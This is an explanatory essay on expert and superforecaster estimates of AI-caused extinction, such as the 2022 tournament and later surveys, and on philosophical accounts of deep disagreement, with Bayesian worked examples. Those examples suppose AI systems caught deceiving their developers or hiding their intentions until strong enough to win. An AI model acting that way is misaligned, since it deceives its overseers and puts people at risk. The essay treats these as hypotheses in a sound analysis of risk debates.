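# Disagreement about conclusions and disagreement about valid reasoning in forecasts of AI catastrophe

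## What forecasts of AI doom are and how far apart they lie

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity or do it comparable, permanent harm. In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked AI experts and generalists with strong forecasting records how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert answered 3%, about eight times the median generalist's 0.38%. Individual forecasts differ much more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who regards it as effectively zero.

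### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and improve forecasts, ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research had identified as the most accurate participants in earlier government-funded tournaments. The questions in those tournaments were about events a year or two ahead, such as foreign elections, changes in the price of gold, and protests in a particular country. Superforecasters are therefore generalists with a measured record, but only on short-run questions. The other 89 were domain experts on a specific danger, such as AI, nuclear war or engineered disease. The organisers classified them by publication record and work history, neither of which measures forecasting skill. Only some of the 89 specialised in AI, and the 3% comes from that subgroup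 alone.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words.

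Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash. Paying for accuracy was harder, since nobody can settle a question about 2100 for most of a century. As a substitute, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted the other participants' forecasts well. The best predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of every risk. That is weaker evidence for the low estimates than it sounds. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would answer, and they are a small community whose members talk to one another a lot. (The pattern did also hold among the experts taken alone.)

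The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other topic, at least in percentage points. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would cause one by 2100, while superforecasters gave 2.13%. For extinction from any cause, the median forecast was 6% among all experts and 1% among superforecasters.

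The gap on AI is larger for extinction when measured as a ratio (nearly eightfold, against less than sixfold for catastrophe) but larger for catastrophe when measured in percentage points (about ten, against under three for extinction). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the right measure depends on what one wants the forecast for. Someone who multiplies probability by damage to decide how much to spend on prevention needs the ratio. With eight billion people alive, a 3% risk of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% risk to about 30 million. Someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe under a ceiling of, say, 5% needs the probability itself, and the superforecasters' estimate is already under that ceiling.

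Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and no result would arrive soon enough to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

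Neither median comes from a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Karger also worried about bias from people who never signed up. Three superforecasters told him they would rather not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the 0.38% may be higher than superforecasters in general would give. He suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them, which would bias the 3% downwards, while the experts' ties to effective altruism would tend to bias it upwards.

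### What P(doom) measures

Such a number is commonly called P(doom), after the notation for the probability of an event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. Each person weighs how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make it pursue the goals its developers intend (the problem of alignment), how well governments will respond, and whatever else they think matters.

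A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given their evidence. Two people can hold different probabilities for the same claim without either having made an arithmetic mistake. Someone who assigns a 3% probability to an event should be willing to pay up to about $3 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on a ticket for human extinction, but the same 3% should still affect how much the person would give up to make extinction less likely.

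People are bad at putting numbers on very small probabilities. When the XPT team surveyed the general public, respondents who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%, while others who answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events, gave 1 in 15 million. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting under the Institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed an eightfold gap.

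The meaning of "doom" varies too. It can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. Some forecasters use looser definitions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, and included harm that people, organisations or states might do with AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his figure among estimates of extinction from loss of control, a narrower outcome.

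Even careful writers sometimes misstate what a forecast covers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at one in six, with about ten percentage points of that from AI. Ord's estimate ran to about 2120 and covered any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which need not kill everyone. The XPT's organisers spent roughly six months on definitions to avoid this kind of confusion. Under their strict definition, AI causes extinction only if it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The two groups in the tournament were therefore answering the same question, even though they disagreed.

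### Base rates and calibration

For many risks, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a reference class of similar past cases. Asteroid strikes are the standard example, because forecasters can use the geological record to estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. The XPT's experts and superforecasters gave virtually the same probability of extinction from natural causes of this kind by 2100, 0.004%, which is equivalent to about one such extinction every two million years.

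Before the tournament, Karger had thought the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. He took the groups' agreement on natural risks as some evidence against that. For those risks, the groups could work from a record of past events. There is no record of past machine takeovers, so someone forecasting AI risk has to use a looser reference class, such as new technologies in general, or do without one.

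Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and what happens. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will occur. Checking this takes many settled questions, like those on which superforecasters earned their name, so the check is nearly useless for extinction. The AI experts gave a 97% chance that AI will not have destroyed humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 99.6%. Survival would therefore barely favour one group over the other, and after extinction no one would be left to compare the forecasts. Shorter-term questions from the same tournament have started to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 of them.

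### Surveys since 2022

For the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026); a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. The self-selected audience of an event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on a slightly altered version of the question. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and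 may lack general forecasting skill. A further round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The organisers used the XPT's threshold for catastrophe, more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, but asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

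| Forecasters | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT, AI experts | 2022 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% |
| XPT, superforecasters | 2022 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
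| Metaculus users (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% (from a mean) |
| LEAP, experts | mid-2026 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP, experts | mid-2026 | Catastrophe from AI by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

(Metaculus is an online platform that pools its users' forecasts. All the other figures are medians.)

The LEAP experts' overall probability of catastrophe is probably below 10%, since a person's overall probability is the average of their probabilities under each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. The XPT's experts gave 12% in 2022, but they were different people, and the XPT drew heavily on effective altruists, so the change of panel could account for all of the drop. The published highlights of the LEAP wave don't include a superforecasters' median for catastrophe, so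 we can't tell from them whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed.

Superforecasters, experts and the public also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters put its probability at 70%, the experts at 62% and the public at 35%, so the superforecasters do not generally dismiss harm from AI. They doubt the extreme outcome, and forecasts of that can differ by far more than they did in the XPT. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people in 2023 because they disagreed, and the two camps put the probability at 20% and 0.12%.

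### What the two groups disagree about

In the XPT, the low forecasts came only partly from doubts about AI progress. The experts' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written rationales, the more worried participants expected alignment to be difficult and people to deploy powerful systems anyway. The less worried had more faith in alignment research, and in regulation or collective restraint to keep risky systems out of use.

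All of these are claims about AI and how societies handle it, so the gap can be read as a difference of opinion about facts, though an unusually large one. Two other results fit that reading less well. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered disease, which suggests that the gap reflects something broader than their views of AI. And months of paid argument barely changed either side's estimates. Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), the working paper on the tournament, identifies the most pressing practical question as why the superforecasters were so unmoved by the experts' much higher estimates, and the experts by the superforecasters' lower ones. Perhaps each side understood the other's arguments and judged the facts differently. Or they may have disagreed about how to reason about AI, with one side thinking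 that a chain of reasoning about machines nobody has built yet cannot support a number like 3%, however plausible each link, and the other thinking that it can.

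## How to tell a dispute about conclusions from a dispute about reasoning

In an object-level disagreement, the parties accept the same ways of reasoning but reach different conclusions about the world. In a meta-level disagreement, they dispute which ways of reasoning or kinds of evidence can support a conclusion. Either kind of disagreement, or a mixture of the two, could produce a gap like the one between the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

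A working test is whether the parties can name a finding or a procedure that both would accept as settling the matter. Suppose one forecaster expects the computing power behind the largest AI training runs to double every year for the next four years, a 16-fold increase, and another expects it to quadruple every year, a 256-fold increase. They may argue fiercely about chip factories and power stations, but their disagreement is object-level because both would accept a careful count of the chips four years from now.

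Suppose the topic is a six-step argument for catastrophe: people build AI more capable than themselves, it acquires goals of its own, those goals conflict with human survival, its developers don't notice in time, nobody manages to stop it, and it succeeds in killing everyone. One forecaster thinks each step is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, multiplies the six numbers, and gets 26%. Another gives each step 50% and gets 1.6%. These two disagree about conclusions, because they use the same method and differ only in the probabilities they put into it. A third forecaster won't multiply at all. He doesn't object to any particular step, but he thinks that a chain of reasoning this long, about machines nobody has built, can't support a forecast. He disagrees with the other two about reasoning, so better evidence about whether developers would notice in time would hardly change his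 mind.

Some people do hold the third forecaster's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 2023 collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics. One skeptic, called Blake in the paper, objected to a concerned participant that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory is firmly grounded in something like mathematics. He said he was not dismissing the individual points in the case for AI risk.

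When a dispute turns out to be about method, one can repeat the test on the method. Both sides might agree, for example, to collect old six-step arguments about new technologies and count how many had conclusions that came true. They would then disagree about reasoning but share a way to settle the disagreement. If they disagree about basic standards of evidence and share none that could settle the dispute, they have what philosophers call a deep disagreement. This is the extreme case of meta-level disagreement, and many disputes over method are much less severe.

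For forecasts of extinction, one has to apply the test to the reasons behind each forecast, and look for a finding short of extinction that would show both parties that one of them had misjudged. The outcome can't serve as that finding, because survival would be very weak evidence for either of the tournament's groups over the other.

A dispute can be about conclusions even if nobody can obtain the finding that would settle it. Two historians may disagree permanently about an event because all its records burned, but if they both know exactly what sort of document would settle the question, their dispute is still about conclusions. The same is true when someone is too stubborn to accept a result that he should accept by his own standards.

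A more serious weakness is that people are poor judges of what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their forecasts of existential catastrophe would change if, by 2030, AIs had killed people in two separate events, the second deadlier than the first. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question, this was among the developments that would most raise their forecasts. When they spent an hour or more, the median participant said it would lower the forecast, from 28.4% to 17%, though one would have gone to 90% and another to 6%. Answers to "what would settle this for you?" are evidence about the kind of dispute, but they vary so much that one shouldn't rely on any single answer.

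### Disputes that are easy to mistake for disputes over method

Some disputes persist despite much argument because people mean different things by a word, such as "doom". The remedy is to agree on a definition and ask again. Participants in the 2023 study all forecast the probability of the same outcome, which was either extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This definition leaves little room for a merely verbal disagreement. Vague words can still contribute to a dispute about method, however. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, one participant wrote that the case for AI risk depends on ambiguous concepts such as "intelligence", and that arguments of this type have often turned out wrong. This objection is about what such arguments can support, so defining the terms more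 precisely wouldn't answer it.

Disputes over values concern what to do about a risk, or how bad the outcome would be. Two people can both put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and disagree about whether that justifies halting AI development. People with very different forecasts can also agree on policy. One skeptic in the 2023 study held that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

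Two sides may also disagree because one has evidence the other lacks. An employee of an AI company, for example, may have watched an unreleased system do something alarming and be unable to say so. If the two sides would agree once everyone had seen the same evidence, they don't disagree about how to reason. Private evidence is a plausible source of disagreement about AI, since companies do keep secrets, but it can't explain much of a gap between two groups of outsiders who have spent weeks reading the same material.

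Differences in priors are harder to classify. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. If one forecaster starts at 1% and another at 20%, and they agree on how strongly any new finding should count, they differ in their conclusions and enough evidence should bring them together. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lack of movement in their study partly to the groups starting with different priors and then receiving little new evidence, because other people's online comments are not much evidence about what AI will do. But if the first forecaster derived the 1% from how rarely species die out, and the second thinks that record has no bearing on AI, their priors differ because they disagree about method.

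On internet forums where people debate AI risk, "meta-level argument" often has another meaning, an argument about the person arguing. Someone points out that a chief executive profits from making AI sound powerful, or that a critic has been wrong before, without addressing the argument itself. Such points can be good evidence, but two people who trade them may share every standard of reasoning, and whether the executive owns stock is a factual question. Credibility becomes a question of method only when people distrust each other because of how they reason. There are signs of this in the 2023 study. Concerned participants said that alignment researchers changing their minds about AI risk by 2030 would be among the most informative developments, while the median skeptic expected to learn nothing from it. The researchers think participants treated a change of mind as a sign that new evidence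 had turned up, and that each group expected this only of people whose reasoning it trusted.

### Deep disagreement

The philosophical literature on disputes with no common standard starts from Robert Fogelin's "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985). Fogelin begins with a couple deciding what order to run their errands in. They can argue about it because they both know the local streets and both dislike melted ice cream, though neither says so. Fogelin calls an argument normal when the parties share background beliefs and preferences, as well as procedures for resolving disagreements. If two baseball fans disagree about which of two players hit more triples last year, they look it up in a record book. One of them could point out a misprint in the book, but a fan who asked why anybody should trust record books at all would no longer be having the same discussion.

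In Fogelin's account, a deep disagreement comes from a clash between the "framework propositions" that normally stay in the background. The parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and their disagreement persists even after they have answered each other's ordinary criticisms and agreed on the facts. Fogelin's main examples are moral. People on both sides of the abortion debate can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat. Supporters and opponents of affirmative action can accept the same history and statistics, while one side thinks only individuals have moral claims and the other thinks groups have them too.

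Fogelin thought that people could not resolve such disputes by stating the framework propositions openly and arguing about them directly, because each proposition belongs to a whole system of beliefs, models and habits of thought that support one another. He concluded that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement. He also held that argument loses its point in such a disagreement, since giving someone a reason means appealing to something he already accepts. Even someone who accuses an opponent of bias assumes that they share an idea of what an unbiased person would say.

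Fogelin took the underlying idea from *On Certainty*, the last notebooks of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein observed that our questions and doubts depend on some propositions being exempt from doubt, "like hinges on which those turn". A typical hinge is the proposition that one has hands. A person who seriously doubted it would have no better-established fact to check it against. Wittgenstein imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He thought we could offer them reasons, but only up to a point, and that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion."

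Michael Lynch, another philosopher, recast the idea in terms of epistemic principles, which are principles about which ways of forming beliefs are reliable. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes the four conditions that Lynch set for a disagreement to count as deep. In paraphrase:

1. The parties share a goal, such as having true beliefs.
2. Their principles recommend different methods for the same subject, and the methods can produce incompatible beliefs.
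3. No further principle that both accept would settle the matter.
4. Each side can justify its principle only by relying on that same principle.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, illustrate it with two invented characters. Susan trusts her senses. Sally, whenever she seems to see a lake, concludes that there is no lake and that a simulation is feeding her the experience, but she always acts as if the lake were there and so comes to no harm. Susan can defend her method by pointing out that the many things she seemed to see were really there. But her only evidence that they were there is that she saw them, and Sally can compile an equally good record using her own method. Lynch and Silva say that one person gives another a reason only if the other, reasoning consistently from her own principles, would recognise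 it as one. By that standard, neither woman has given the other a reason to switch.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe easily meet the first two conditions. Both camps want accurate forecasts, and reasoning from past cases gives different answers from reasoning from a theory of how AI will behave. They don't seem to meet the fourth condition. A superforecaster who defends her methods by their past accuracy is in a much better position than Susan, because people who prefer long theoretical arguments can check who won an election or what happened to the price of gold without accepting her methods. The camps also dispute whether success on such questions is evidence of accuracy about extinction, and there they may find that they have no shared principle, as in Lynch's third condition. So their disagreement has one of the marks of a deep disagreement, but it is not like Susan and Sally's.

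The comparison with hinges is weaker still, because sensible people doubt that long arguments about the future usually fail, and those who believe it can say why. Neither is true of a hinge such as "I have hands". Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, similarly objected that Fogelin's own examples were far more ordinary than the certainties that interested Wittgenstein. *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* credits the philosopher Lagewaard with a related objection to Lynch, that the standard examples of deep disagreement involve principles that people derive from more basic ones, which are not in dispute. For example, people who disagree about the reliability of some scientific test usually agree that perception and memory are reliable. Both camps in the AI debate seem to agree on such basic principles too.

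### Critics who think such disputes can be settled

Most philosophers who write on deep disagreement share Fogelin's pessimism, according to Melchior, but the dissenters have arguments that matter for forecasting. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, pointed out that two people can resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgment. Suppose you and I remember different winners of the 1955 World Series, and we each find an equally good encyclopedia that supports our own answer. We should then both say that we don't know who won, which ends our disagreement even though the question stays open. Feldman saw no reason to treat framework propositions differently. A person's total evidence supports such a proposition, counts against it, or does neither, and if the parties compare their evidence, there is a rational response for both.

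Suspending judgment works less well when the answer has to be a number. Feldman allows that people with degrees of belief could resolve a disagreement by arriving at the same degree, but they would still have to choose which one. For the two camps in the 2023 study, at 20% and 0.12%, the ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference as equally large anywhere on the scale, is about 1.5%. The skeptics would think 10% absurdly high, while the concerned camp would see accepting 1.5% as close to giving up their position. To choose between the averages, they would need to agree on a method, which they lacked to begin with. They could also decline to give a number, but that takes a side in the dispute over whether anyone can put a probability on a catastrophe of this kind. Henderson (2020) notes another reading of Fogelin, in which he was mainly concerned with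 the role of common ground in argument. On that reading, his point largely stands even if both parties ought to suspend judgment.

Lugg agreed that reason may be unable to decide an issue here and now, but denied that this makes argument pointless. He argued that people who disagree about fundamentals expose hidden weaknesses in each other's views, find faults in their own, and shift position. On this view, arguing produces the shared ground that Fogelin had made a precondition for it. The 2023 collaboration gives Lugg only partial support. Participants argued for eight weeks and could summarise the other side's case well, so argument was clearly still possible between them. But they ended up nearly as far apart as they started, although eight weeks is a short time in which to test a claim about how consensus forms over years.

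Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, argued that people need enough shared language to understand each other and certain shared commitments and skills for conducting an argument, but no particular shared beliefs about its topic. On her account, Fogelin went wrong by taking trivial cases, such as the errands, as his model of successful argument. People with much in common do argue by appealing to what they share, but it doesn't follow that people with less in common can't argue productively. For example, an expert can supply a layperson with missing facts as they argue. Phillips also thought that giving up a belief takes time, and that people get better at stating their background assumptions by arguing with those who don't share them.

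Phillips's position helps to show where the difficulty lies in the AI case. The two camps shared rules for conducting a discussion, but they had no agreed rule for how much a theoretical argument should count. It is hard to say whether such a rule belongs to "beliefs about the topic" or "conduct of the argument". If it belongs to conduct, the dispute would be hard to resolve by Phillips's own account.

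In *Wittgensteinian hinge epistemology and deep disagreement* (2021), Duncan Pritchard accepts that all rational evaluation depends on hinges, which are commitments that we don't evaluate, but he holds that people with different hinges can still persuade one another. As Melchior explains the proposal, the parties use the beliefs and hinges they share to change each other's wider set of beliefs, which can indirectly shift the disputed hinges.

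Dale Turner and Larry Wright, who defend a version of Fogelin's view, draw the most useful distinction for forecasting. They separate the claim that the parties can't settle a dispute by argument from the much bolder claim that they can't settle it rationally. Arguing is only one way to change a reasonable person's mind. The skeptics in the 2023 study mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but said they would revise their views in response to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. An experiment might therefore bring them closer to the concerned group even if further argument would not.

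### Reference classes and extraordinary claims

The clear cases above were clear because each involved only one sort of question. Choosing a reference class involves several.

How often new technologies have wiped out their inventors is a matter of fact. Whether advanced AI resembles those technologies is partly a matter of fact too, since it depends on questions such as whether AI systems come to pursue their own goals, and both camps would regard experiments on that as relevant. But no past case resembles AI closely, so forecasters have to decide how much a loose resemblance should count against a detailed argument that this time is different. Wesley, a concerned participant, told Blake that sticking close to reference classes is less appropriate for AI than for most forecasting. No experiment on AI systems would directly show whether Wesley is right.

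The choice of reference class is partly factual and partly methodological. One can often separate the two by asking whether the parties would agree on the forecast if they agreed on all the facts about the proposed class. If they would, their disagreement about the choice is factual.

The best-known example from the 2023 study is hard to classify even with this method. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will kill everyone, since humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity will keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself. They had in mind what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out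 on most continents.

I would call this dispute meta-level because the two camps use different pieces of history to decide what counts as ordinary. It resembles an object-level dispute in that they share a maxim and differ over how to apply it, but the maxim applies only after they have made that decision. The usual remedies for an object-level dispute therefore fail. Both camps could agree on how long humanity has survived, what happened to the mammoths, and every other date and extinct species, and still disagree, much as the two sides in Fogelin's abortion example agree about the heartbeat. However, findings about AI could make one of the two histories look like a much better guide.

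The groups shared a second maxim, that long chains of specific events are unlikely. Skeptics applied it to extinction, reasoning that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while many in the concerned group applied it to survival, which they thought required many things to go right. A participant called Teshi named these habits "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding. If extinction requires all four, its probability is about 6%, but if survival requires all four, the probability of extinction is about 94%.

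Much of this disagreement is about the world, though it looks like a clash between two styles of thought. The skeptics think a single working safeguard is enough to save humanity, while the other group thinks a single failure is enough to doom it. Engineers can often answer this sort of question about reactors and aircraft. Learning more about how an AI catastrophe would unfold could, in principle, show which view is closer to the truth. This disagreement is therefore more likely to be settled than the one over what counts as extraordinary, even though Rosenberg and colleagues list both among the groups' differences in worldview.

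### If the difference is one of degree

One objection to examples like these is that method and belief can't be separated at all. Someone who trusts base rates because they think the world usually changes slowly is relying on a belief about the world. *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a creationist and a scientist who disagree about the age of the Earth and soon find that they also disagree about whether carbon dating is reliable. Their second disagreement is about what counts as good evidence, but it is also about a fact of physics.

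*On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements* (2022) holds that all disagreements are deep to the extent that they are real disagreements, and that deep disagreements do not differ in kind from normal ones. Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement". He argues that Fogelin introduced it as a technical term, but later writers have analysed it as though it were an everyday concept like knowledge, and so they disagree about what it means, which cases are typical, and whether anyone can resolve them. He recommends studying particular kinds of disagreement directly, especially the kind that has no rational resolution. *Deep Disagreement (Part 1)* (2022) keeps the term and explores the idea that some deep disagreements are deeper than others.

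The objection is right that there is no sharp line, but that doesn't make every dispute about AI risk equally a dispute about method. The Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* takes roughly the view that they all are. It treats the debate over existential risk as fundamentally a disagreement about how to reason under radical uncertainty, because nobody has seen superintelligence and the evidence underdetermines the conclusion. But evidence also underdetermines the conclusion in plenty of object-level disputes, including the one about computing power four years from now. Participants in the 2022 tournament also differed over economic growth and the difficulty of alignment, and some of those disagreements will look different with more evidence.

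A distinction of degree can still be measured roughly. The forecaster in the earlier example, who gives each of the six steps 80% and arrives at 26%, could ask a doubter whose own forecast is 1% to grant all six numbers for the sake of argument. If the doubter's forecast rises to 26%, the whole gap came from the steps, and research on the steps could close it. If it rises only to 3%, most of the gap comes from how much the doubter thinks such an argument can show. Most people's forecasts would probably fall in between. Their answers would be shaky, as the ten-minute and one-hour forecasts were, but the two of them could use even a rough answer to decide what to work on next.

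Without such an exercise, each side tends to answer questions the other hasn't asked. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that concerned readers who want to know why skeptics disagree may be disappointed to find few rebuttals of specific arguments and many repeated claims that the distant future is hard to predict. Skeptical readers may be just as frustrated that the concerned group can't always say exactly how it expects the threat to arise. The researchers don't know why the groups differ in this way, but they suggest a mixture of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality and social incentives. They describe their remarks on worldview as observations, since a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. Because the study had 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed, it can show that disputes over method occur among informed forecasters, but not how large a part those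 disputes play in the wider debate.

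## Why shared evidence ends one kind of dispute and not the other

Bayes' rule, the standard account in probability theory of how evidence should change a belief, makes the distinction more precise. It is simplest in odds. A forecaster who puts doom at 20% thinks it a quarter as likely as its absence, so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. When evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

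The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if doom is coming, divided by its probability if doom is not coming. Evidence that is ten times as likely if doom is coming multiplies the odds of doom by ten. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Two people can therefore differ in their prior odds or in the ratios they assign to new evidence. More evidence tends to shrink a difference in prior odds, but it can enlarge a difference in ratios.

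### Four findings

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned camp put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the skeptical camp put it at 0.12%. Suppose each camp is a single forecaster, and over several years researchers catch four AI systems deceiving their developers, each more seriously than the last. If both forecasters think each finding is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the four findings multiply each forecaster's odds by 10,000. The concerned forecaster's odds rise from 0.25 to 2,500, a probability of 99.96%, and the skeptic's rise from about 0.0012 to 12, a probability of 92%.

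A different skeptic might also start at 0.12% but think that a world in which AI turns out fine would produce just as many findings of this kind as one in which it causes a catastrophe. This skeptic's likelihood ratio is 1, so the forecast stays at 0.12% no matter how many findings there are.

| Findings so far | Concerned, ratio 10 | Skeptic, ratio 10 | Skeptic, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
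| 1 | 71% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 96% | 11% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 55% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 92% | 0.12% |

The skeptic in the last column accepts all four findings, but he may think, for example, that the researchers designed their experiments to provoke deception and would have found some in any case.

Even when both forecasters use a ratio of 10, their odds differ by a factor of about 208 at every stage. The gap between their probabilities widens from 20 percentage points to about 85 after two findings, and anyone who checked at that point would conclude that evidence was driving them apart. The gap later closes only because a probability can't exceed 100%. If the four findings had been reassuring instead, each with a ratio of one tenth, both forecasts would have dropped to almost nothing, but one would still have been about 200 times the other. The higher forecast would have implied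 200,000 expected deaths and the lower about 1,000.

A less extreme skeptic might give each finding a ratio of 2 and end at 1.9%. The two forecasters' different readings of the four findings would then have multiplied the gap in their odds by 625, three times the factor contributed by their priors. Further findings of the same kind would widen the gap more.

(Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if each one takes the earlier findings into account. If all four experiments relied on the same faulty test, the last three add little, and a forecaster who multiplied by ten each time would be counting one finding four times. People can disagree about that too.)

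### A quiet year

Two Bayesians can also move in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose companies deploy much more capable AI for a year and nothing alarming happens. Both forecasters give such a quiet year a 50% chance if no catastrophe is coming. If one is coming, they give a quiet year a 75% chance when the dangerous systems hide their intentions until they are strong enough to win, and a 25% chance when they don't. But the concerned forecaster thinks it 90% likely that dangerous systems would hide their intentions, while the skeptic thinks it 10% likely.

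For the concerned forecaster, a quiet year therefore has a 70% chance if doom is coming. The ratio is 1.4, so the forecast rises from 20% to 26%. For the skeptic, the chance is 30% and the ratio is 0.6, so the forecast falls from 0.12% to 0.07%.

With these numbers, a year of alarming incidents would lower the concerned forecaster's forecast to 13%, so their reasoning does not treat all news as confirmation. A Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so if one possible outcome would raise it, another must lower it. As *Rational Polarization* notes, this means that under standard Bayesian assumptions nobody can predict which way new evidence will shift their own opinion.

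In the 2023 study, the median concerned participant similarly decided on reflection that deadly AI incidents would lower their forecast of catastrophe. If the median figures are treated as one person's, they imply a likelihood ratio of about one half, meaning that this person considers such incidents about twice as likely in worlds that avoid catastrophe as in worlds that don't. One possible reason is that the incidents would frighten governments into acting.

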